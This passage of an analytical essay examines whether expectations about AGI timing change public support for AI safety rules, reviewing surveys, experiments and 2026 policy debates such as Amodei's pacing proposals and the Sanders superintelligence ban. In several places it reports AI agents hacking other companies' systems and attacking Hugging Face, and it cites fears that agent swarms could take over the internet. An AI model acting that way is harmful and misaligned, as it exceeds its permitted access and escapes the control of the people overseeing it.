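| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |

Despite these gaps, Yam says, both groups have little confidence that companies or the government will manage AI well. A sceptical expert could therefore want more regulation in principle, because they distrust companies, and still vote against a particular bill because they doubt the government will write good rules.

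The *Harris AI Poll* by MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, found that both technology experts and the public support government regulation of AI to protect consumers. Even someone who wants the most powerful systems as soon as possible could accept that kind of regulation. AI researchers, though, were much less supportive than the public of immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience.

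The seven-country study found a similar difference among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs. They preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other respondents did, but more strongly preferred that governments, rather than technology companies, write the rules.

Experts' optimism may come partly from who becomes an expert. Yam points out that many experts work in the AI industry, and that people who expected AI to do harm might have left. Experts also have more to gain from AI than most people, so those who expect to benefit personally may not expect society to benefit. A third of the public said they weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them, and they could still come to either view.

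Optimism seems to affect support for building AI more than support for regulating it. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, hopes for high-level machine intelligence correlated strongly with support for developing it (0.69). But Germans who strongly expected AI to make life easier were almost exactly as likely to want legal requirements as those who strongly rejected the idea that it would. The questions concern different technologies and benefits, but the contrast makes sense if many enthusiasts want AI to be built and also checked.

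## Experiments that tell people AI will arrive sooner

Even if a future survey finds that people who expect AGI soon want stricter rules, it won't show that the forecast is the reason. Worrying about AI may make people expect AGI sooner, or following AI news may lead people to both beliefs.

Here are 200 invented people whose forecasts have no effect on what rules they want.

| Group | People | Expect AGI soon | Want strict rules |
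|---|---|---|---|
| Follow AI news closely | 100 | 80% | 70% |
| Don't follow it | 100 | 30% | 40% |

Within each group, people who expect AGI soon are exactly as likely as the others to want strict rules. Overall, however, 68 of the 110 people who expect AGI soon want strict rules (62%), compared with 42 of the other 90 (47%). A pollster who didn't ask about news habits would find this gap of 15 percentage points and might well conclude that people's forecasts caused it.

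Pollsters can adjust for news habits if they ask about them, but not for influences they did not measure. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who reads a forecast that AI will arrive soon. People who follow the news and people who tend to worry are then spread roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference in support that is too large to be chance must come from what people read.

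### A forecast of 2026, 2030 or 2060

The most direct test so far is *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in *The Journal of Politics* by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. A control group read no forecast. The other three read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace many kinds of workers, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060.

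All participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how much they worried about losing work. They also rated policies including limits on automation, funding for job retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not increase worry about job losses or support for any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ. Reading that AI would take people's jobs seems to have worried participants a little, regardless of the date given.

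Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from Menon's university, UC Merced. The researchers suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable than an imminent one. But the three effects could also have been almost equal, because with groups of this size, a rise of 0.12 standard deviations is statistically significant and a rise of 0.10 is not.

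### What the result can rule out

Each group had about 610 people, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(1/610 + 1/610), or about 0.057 standard deviations. At the usual 5% significance level, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations (2.8 standard errors), or about 8 percentage points for a policy that 60% of people support. It would have missed a true effect of 5 points more than half the time.

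Menon and Zhang's result therefore makes it unlikely that reading an early date raised support by 10 points or more. It doesn't rule out a rise of 3 or 4 points, which could still decide a close vote.

A bigger problem is that the forecasts hardly changed what people expected. The usual account is that people who expect AI sooner fear it more and so support safety measures more, which requires their expectations to change first. Respondents who read about rapid progress predicted that automation might come somewhat sooner, but the dates they read did not meaningfully change when they thought jobs would be lost. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn".

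A rough estimate from the AIMS data puts the correlation between expected date and support for slowing AI at −0.15. If that correlation were entirely causal, bringing people's forecasts forward by one standard deviation would raise support by 0.15 standard deviations. A text that brought them forward by only a fifth of a standard deviation would raise support by 0.03, and detecting that would take about 17,400 people per group. The experiment is decent evidence about the effect of *telling* people that AI will arrive soon, which a campaign group needs to know when deciding whether to publicise early forecasts. But it is very weak evidence about the effect of *believing* it, which anyone predicting how voters will react when AI visibly takes over whole occupations needs to know.

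The policies also concern jobs rather than catastrophe. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone in 2030 has no particular reason to want more job retraining. Of these policies, limits on automation come closest to slowing AI down, but people could support them only to protect wages. The survey also covered increasing funding for AI research, which could speed AI up as easily as make it safer.

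Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test whether people found the expert forecasts credible, and that a single survey can't track how anyone's views change. Their respondents answered more than two years before the widely reported incidents of 2026, and a forecast of AI taking over most kinds of work within three years may sound less far-fetched now.

### How close a risk feels

Menon and Zhang connect their result to earlier research in which making people feel closer to a risk did not necessarily increase their support for policies against it. Much of that research draws on construal-level theory, which holds that people think concretely about near things and abstractly about distant ones, whether the distance is in time, in space, in likelihood or in how much the people involved resemble them. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest may think about the couple's love for each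 other, but the day before, the guest may think about what to wear. If the theory is right, people should think of particular jobs or cyberattacks when they imagine AGI in 2028, but have only a vague sense of change when they imagine it in 2060.

However, the effect of time on how people think may be tiny. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) tested the theory on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. They measured whether people thought about actions in terms of their purpose or the concrete steps involved. The effect of distance in time was 0.92 standard deviations in the original experiment, but only 0.08 when they repeated it with 2,941 people. The effects of distance in space and of likelihood were even smaller, and neither was distinguishable from zero. These experiments didn't measure policy support, but if an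 earlier date hardly changes how concretely people think, it is less surprising that an earlier date for AI didn't change which policies people wanted.

Climate researchers have tried the same approach for years, with little success. The trade magazine Lab Manager describes a review in which 25 of 30 studies failed to show that making climate change feel closer increased climate action. Counting failures probably makes the evidence look worse than it is, because small experiments usually miss small effects. But in the same review, only nine of 26 studies showed a positive association between feeling close to climate change and acting on it. In some studies, people were more willing to act when they thought of climate change as affecting distant places.

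One climate experiment closely resembles Menon and Zhang's. Researchers told people that the climate would leave the range of recorded history in 2020, 2047 or 2066, to find out which date would most increase support for climate policy. The effects depended on people's politics and where they lived, although the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions* explains that 2020 might seem the most motivating date because it was the closest. Some of the largest changes in policy support were among American conservatives, and an average across everyone can hide a change like that. Averages could also hide differences in how people respond to AI forecasts, particularly as Democrats and Republicans already differ on whether AI is developing too quickly.

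Making a threat feel closer may also change what people base their decisions on without changing their average level of support. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* reports two experiments in which people who thought of climate change as distant relied more on their scepticism when deciding whether to support action, while people who thought of it as close relied more on their fear. An early AGI date might therefore increase support only among people who already fear AI. The evidence is mixed, because the pattern appeared when the researchers used the fear people reported but not when they tried to induce fear.

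Making a risk feel closer can sometimes change policy views a great deal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people spend a few minutes using an AI system to write a story about their own life. In the stories from one experiment, 1,007 participants waited 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In those from the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the day of 894 participants.

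People who wrote their own story felt closer to the problem than people who read an expert's, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effect on policy attitudes was 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also used better policy questions in the second experiment, which may explain some of the difference. In both experiments, the effects were generally larger among people who knew little about the subject.

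A date alone is a much weaker prompt than a story about one's own life. Participants also learned from the stories what would go wrong and for whom, so they may have changed their minds because they learned how much they rely on satellites rather than because the danger felt close. An experiment that gave people an early date for AGI and a detailed account of its consequences might change their views on safety rules, but it wouldn't show which one caused the change.

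### Warnings about danger instead of dates

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how attendees' views changed during the event, which lasted about an hour. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed surveys both before and after.

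The first question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and six chose a lower one.

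People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Before the event, estimates had not differed significantly by how familiar people were with the subject, so the talk left newcomers more worried than experts.

Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who *strongly* agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Almost everyone had agreed beforehand, so overall agreement had little room to rise. Agreeing also doesn't commit anyone to a particular law, so plenty of people who oppose a pause could agree.

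The study had no control group, so the talk may not have caused all of these changes. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left because they were unconvinced, the results overstate the effect. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers was the speaker.

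The surveys didn't ask when people expected AGI, and Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky decline to name a date. If the talk did change minds, it may have done so without making anyone expect AGI sooner. That would fit the AIMS data, in which perceived risk was the best predictor of support for restrictions.

Reading about catastrophe can also change some views of AI without changing others. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from articles on the dangers of AI. One warned that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power. Afterwards, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers did not appear to change. It was unclear whether their views changed on whether people might lose control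 of AI, the belief closest to existential risk.

This test compared the same people before and after reading, so it too lacked a control group. The questions about safety testing also differed between the two surveys, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. Hou and colleagues gave the same questions to several hundred other people, who read neutral explanations of AI, and comparing the two groups' answers would remove the problem. It is also unclear how lower confidence in testing affects support for safety measures. One reader might conclude that the government should halt development until tests improve, and another that a law requiring tests would be useless.

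A much larger experiment did have a control group and measure demand for government action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, and the control group read nothing. The statements did not differ on when AI would arrive. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

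| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% in the control group to about 71%. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The experiment provides better evidence than the Harvard surveys provide that expecting more harm from AI leads people to want more government action. But the fictitious politician also promised to protect workers, and some readers may have liked that promise without becoming more pessimistic.

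People who want politicians to "intervene" may not want safety rules, since governments can also intervene to speed AI up. When people chose specific policies, all three statements raised support for tighter constraints on big technology companies by similar small amounts. Bringing up the subject seems to have affected this outcome about as much as the message did.

The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less willing to sign a petition. Many people said they would sign one, but only about 3% of the sample signed one on the website. More support for regulation in a survey may therefore not predict more letters to politicians or bigger protests.

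Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in the policies they wanted. But if the groups had shrunk evenly, the follow-up would have missed an effect half the original size nearly three times in four. The effects didn't grow, but they may not have vanished completely.

An increase of 6.7 points is about 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment with groups the size of Menon and Zhang's would miss an effect that size about a third of the time. So although the pessimistic statement measurably changed policy views and the early forecasts didn't, their true effects could be closer than these results suggest.

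Support for a policy can rise even when people feel no more threatened. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, some of whom were asked to use generative AI. Those who used it didn't feel at greater risk and liked the technology more, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policies.

### The missing experiment

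No published experiment appears to have varied the AGI arrival date given to participants and then measured their support for AI safety rules. Field's reading test came close, but it was very small and had no question about rules.

Three newer experiments address part of this question. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a plan to survey 1,500 Americans and measure outcomes including support for regulating AI. They vary whether people watch a video about technology replacing workers or one about technology making them more productive, and the experiment does not involve when AI will arrive. They have not posted results. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* is a registered experiment that gives online workers one of six kinds of information about AI and measures outcomes including support for global cooperation on it. *Anticipating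 AI* studies beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, but its researchers have withheld the design and outcome measures to keep them from participants.

A proper test would have to separately change people's beliefs about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it is, because an earlier date should matter much more to people who think AGI is dangerous than to people who don't. Researchers could randomly assign each person an early or a late forecast and, independently, an argument that AGI is dangerous or an argument that it is safe. Participants would then say when they expect AGI and how dangerous they think it is, so that researchers could check whether each text had changed their beliefs. Finally, they would rate specific measures, such as a law requiring independent tests from next year or a two-year pause.

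Cost is probably one reason nobody has run this experiment. Suppose an early date raised support by five points more among people who had read that AGI is dangerous than among those who had read that it is safe. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or roughly 12,500 in total, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed in three countries. The texts would also have to change people's forecasts far more than Menon and Zhang's did.

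## How the link is used in debates about AI risk

People who argue about AI risk often appeal to forecasts without evidence that forecasts change anyone's mind. Some say AGI is so far off that safety work can wait, and others say it is so close that governments must act at once. Critics reply that the people giving these warnings profit from them, or that surveys showing experts are worried mostly reach those who were already worried.

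### "AGI is far off, so safety can wait"

In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet landed. Stuart Russell answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The two comparisons assume different amounts of warning. A colony fills up over decades, so settlers could start planning at the first signs of crowding, but a lack of air would kill them on the first day. Whether someone who expects AGI in 2060 should follow Ng's advice therefore depends on whether serious problems would show up early enough to fix, which is also what LeCun and Russell disagree about when they discuss aviation. Ng no longer needs to argue that AGI is far off, since he now denies that AI could plausibly wipe people out.

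Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses a narrower version of the argument, although he warns about AI himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing AI down "made little sense" in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He argues that nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

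This argument for delaying a slowdown doesn't justify delaying research. Amodei was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, when models were far weaker than in 2023. The organisers of the 2023 letter had also proposed that companies and outside experts use the pause to agree on shared safety protocols, which doesn't require a model capable of deception. Governments could have spent the same months learning how to check whether a company had stopped training, a problem they still hadn't solved three years later.

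The argument also relies on hindsight. In 2023, someone who expected dangerous AI within two years had reason to pause even if researchers could learn little from the models of the day, because a better time might not come. Amodei can now say that more useful models arrived before a catastrophe did, but the people who signed the letter couldn't have known that would happen.

### "AGI is near, so act now"

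In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives. The employees wrote that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wanted an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI down, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

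The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter gave no date, and some didn't have one in mind. The blogger thezvi collected their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought it was urgent to start because many experts considered an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, plausible within two years. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping AI and looked forward to a future with many superintelligences. The Decoder observed that the signatories disagreed with one another.

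A tool for slowing AI down is worth building even for people who doubt it will be needed, so the letter doesn't show that its signatories had short timelines. However, a person who was sure that humans would keep running AI research until 2060 would have had little reason to sign it in 2026.

The number of signatures is also a poor test of the popular assumption. thezvi reports that Andrew Trask counted signatures on the first evening and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. The companies may differ in their employees' forecasts, but also in how many employees heard about the letter and how their managers felt about it. Trask estimated staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they presumably include people in jobs far from research.

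Amodei went further than the letter that September, when he called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His two reasons were that AI had been improving much faster since roughly that summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He gave a timeframe for one fear, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. But most of his case depends on whether AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them. If they are, the gap will widen whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2040. Someone who expects AGI late could accept this argument, while someone who expects it soon might reject it because they think safety research is keeping up.

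Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, lists its five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally;
- mandatory tests, with the power to block both releases and training;
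- outside evaluators with the same access as employees;
- a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one;
- limits on training or deploying models whose abilities have outgrown their safeguards.

None of these would start on a particular date. The waiting period, for example, would apply whenever a company trained a much more capable model. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because AI will bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. So he expects very powerful AI soon, takes the danger seriously and supports strict rules, but opposes the measure that many others with the same views want most.

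The law Amodei has in mind would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that it could get longer over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic's models will take six more generations to reach a critical level of ability once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because staff could keep improving AI with older models during each wait.

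Häggström himself argues for stopping without using a forecast. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, and slowing to 50 km/h won't prevent a fall. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly when they call for action without naming a date. The comparison assumes that the canyon is near. A driver who thought it was probably 1,000 km away might reasonably keep going for a while, so a forecast still matters if it implies that an early catastrophe is very unlikely.

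In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), bases its case on past events and doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems, and OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover its breach. The three companies had also promised to stop or delay development if it became unsafe, but in the sponsors' view had done nothing meaningful to keep those promises. Casar mentioned speed only once, saying it had taken just four years to get from the first version of ChatGPT to models too powerful to control.

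Sanders wanted restrictions before the incidents and faster progress of summer 2026, so these can't fully explain his position. In March, a draft bill from his office proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres and quoted the 2023 pause letter in support (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). The company employees who endorsed the September bill didn't include dates in their reasons, at least in the statements quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, an engineer at Google DeepMind, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

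A law can depend on a prediction about AI even if it sets no dates. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban any system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, so Congress would have to predict correctly what each trait leads to. One of them is the ability to automate AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models can already do this, so Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI now in use.

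Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also defines superintelligence broadly. It includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call AGI. The bill would look like a recall of current products to someone who thinks such systems already exist, but like a precaution to someone who expects them in 2060.

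Expecting superintelligence soon can also be a reason to hurry. President Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He promised to keep the United States ahead of China and repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme" to control AI. If voters came to share his view of the stakes, expecting superintelligence soon could make them less willing to accept safety rules that might slow American companies.

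### "The warnings serve the companies"

On the day Sanders announced his ban, OpenAI released a new model, Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That gave customers a reason to buy Astra and supporters of the ban a reason to stop OpenAI from building anything stronger.

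Critics have suspected such double uses since 2023. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) that the pause letter exaggerated what AI could do and so helped the companies it was meant to restrain. Elon Musk, one of its best-known signatories, had incorporated his own AI company the month the letter came out. Quartz was sharper in 2026, describing Amodei as delivering a warning from "a podium built out of venture capital".

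Ng and others also accuse large companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they want rules to keep out competitors. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used this term for Amodei's November plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals generally met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

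If complying with a law cost any AI developer $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue, and a start-up with sales of $50 million would spend 40%. The large company might gain more from losing the start-up as a competitor than it paid to comply. Amodei's proposals avoid most of this problem because they would exempt companies well behind the frontier. But a start-up that caught up would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders, so Sacks's charge isn't absurd.

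Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. In the November essay, he responds that the company has often given up revenue, or much of its lead, for the sake of its mission. Its latest steps do look costly. According to Parekh, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better prevent misuse, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. However, its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise makes it harder to treat the delay as proof of sacrifice, though it doesn't prove that the measures were good for business, since the shares had just fallen below their IPO price.

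Other commentators defend Amodei's sincerity. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects the theory that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position, and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. This is an impression of his character, so readers who distrust him have no reason to share it.

The charge of self-interest fits some warnings much better than others. Self-interest can't easily explain why employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a bill under which people could go to prison for up to 20 years for developing what their employers are trying to build. The charge also doesn't apply to academics without a stake in an AI company. It is most useful as a reason not to count a company's statements as independent evidence. If a chief executive says that AGI is near and that the government should regulate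 it, both statements may come from commercial strategy, so they are weak evidence about whether the forecast produced the support for regulation.

Some critics worry instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, calls vague and overhyped ideas about extinction a "smokescreen" that hides more urgent problems, such as discrimination and threats to privacy and workers' rights.

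Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than catastrophic risks to begin with.

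The experiments measured concern, not support for particular laws, and did not test the effect of an earlier date for AGI. They are good evidence that one worry doesn't simply replace the other in people's minds. Attention in a newsroom or a parliament may work differently, because a committee that uses its only hearing of the month to discuss superintelligence can't use it to discuss facial recognition. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher quoted by Scientific American, is concerned about this kind of influence on the agenda for regulation, which surveys of individuals can't rule out.

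### "Expert surveys count believers"

In early 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The figure was the median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe outcome in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. People who warn about AI often cite the figure to show that others share their concern. Critics objected that the questions and the organisation behind them were biased towards alarm.

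Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher believes. Van Erven took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI would be able to do or when.

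Dietterich's objection to that assumption applies to the questions about the effects of high-level machine intelligence. But the figure in the headlines came from a question about future advances in AI, which didn't require the assumption.

Several critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against thinking AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assumed. She also argued that it was worth having at least one survey that asked whether researchers were concerned about existential risk.

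Another worry, which is easier to measure, is whether the people who answered were representative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email her with extra work. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. Grace's team had contacted more people than before to address earlier complaints like this, but only about 15% of them took part.

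Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, which would inflate the apparent level of concern. In the survey, 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. If researchers with this view were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share among all those contacted would be 23%, because 23 worried researchers replying at twice the rate of the other 77 would make up about 37% of the replies. If they were three times as likely to answer, the true share would be 17%, which is still about one in six researchers. Researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same median estimate as the full sample, which is evidence against a very large bias.

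Mitchell would have liked the team to include AI ethics conferences such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. Including researchers from these conferences could make concern about extinction look smaller and support for regulation look larger, as could including the AI ethicists missing from the Summit on Existential Security.

### The cost of a missed date

Toby Ord warns that the public may dismiss everyone who names a year, and this applies even to forecasters who are right about the odds. Paul Christiano gave superintelligence about a one-third chance of arriving within a year, so he thought it more likely not to arrive. Newspapers are more likely to report the one-third figure, and people who remember only that may think he was wrong if superintelligence doesn't arrive.

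| Forecast or warning | When it can be judged | Chance the date passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: superintelligence within a year | November 2027 | about 67% |
| Amodei: rogue agents may be able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | March to September 2027 | not given |
| Wolfe: many experts find an intelligence explosion plausible within two years | July 2028 | not given |
| Kokotajlo: AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental tasks by 2030 | end of 2030 | 50% |

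If AI agents do not take over the internet in 2027, that would not prove Amodei wrong either. He warned about what agents might be able to do, and they could have that ability without using it. Companies might also have prevented a takeover by acting on his warning, in which case a successful safety campaign could later look like a false alarm.

It is hard to tell whether missed dates have damaged support so far. Americans' demand for regulation rose slightly while predicted dates for AGI moved later, but policymakers and journalists follow AI more closely than the public and might be more sensitive to a wrong forecast.

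Amodei thinks the warnings have lost credibility for another reason, their tone. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, covered by SiliconANGLE (2026), he says that "doomerism" peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often used exaggerated language that sounded like religion or science fiction. Attention then shifted to AI's opportunities, although he thinks people were considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. If he is right, advocates who use such language could lose their audience even if none of their predicted dates turn out to be wrong.

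A campaign that opens with "AGI is coming in 2028" can also drive away allies, because it asks people to accept the forecast before they hear about the measure. Someone who fights discrimination by automated hiring systems, and thinks AGI is decades off, might support independent testing of AI but refuse to join the campaign. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that disinformation, lost jobs and safety were real problems, but they opposed the 2023 letter because it described speculative versions of them.

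Sanders has tried to keep the support of both groups. In his *Guardian* article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he lists the effects of AI on the economy, democracy, emotional wellbeing and the upbringing of children before he mentions the fear that superintelligent AI could take control of the planet in the "not-so-distant future". Readers who reject the last point still have several reasons to agree with him, but they may support only the milder measures. His September bill would halt the development of the most powerful systems, which would do little for a worker whose employer already uses an ordinary algorithm to set shifts.

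### Whether advocates should stress short timelines

In April 2022, an anonymous member of the forum LessWrong responded to a run of impressive results from Google, OpenAI and others with a post titled *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The author saw more than a 30% chance that dangerously capable AI was three to seven years away, and wanted leaders of the effective altruism (EA) movement to say so publicly and change their plans. Within days the author retracted the post, calling it rash and apologising for its lack of clear goals.

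The author did not withdraw the forecast, which holds up fairly well. The forecast's three to seven years run from 2025 to 2029, and the attack on Hugging Face fell within them. But the post did not give readers anything to do in response. A frightened reader might have joined a safety team, but might equally have gone to work for an AI company to influence it from inside, or concluded that it was too late for anything to help. By late 2026, some people in San Francisco had concluded that it was too late for legislation to help.

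Those who want to stress short timelines reply that people who think they have decades will put off work that takes years. Wolfe signed the July letter for a similar reason, that an international agreement to slow AI takes time to build. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly complains that political institutions are slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the giant walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If legislators are that slow, advocates may have to issue warnings well before they are sure.

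Others prefer to emphasise how dangerous AI is rather than how soon AGI will arrive. Nate Soares criticised the July letter for what he called softpedalling. It opened with the statement that AI could create a much better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares remarked that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. A bridge with a 2% chance of collapse is too dangerous to use whether it would fall this year or in ten years, so his argument does not depend on when AGI arrives.

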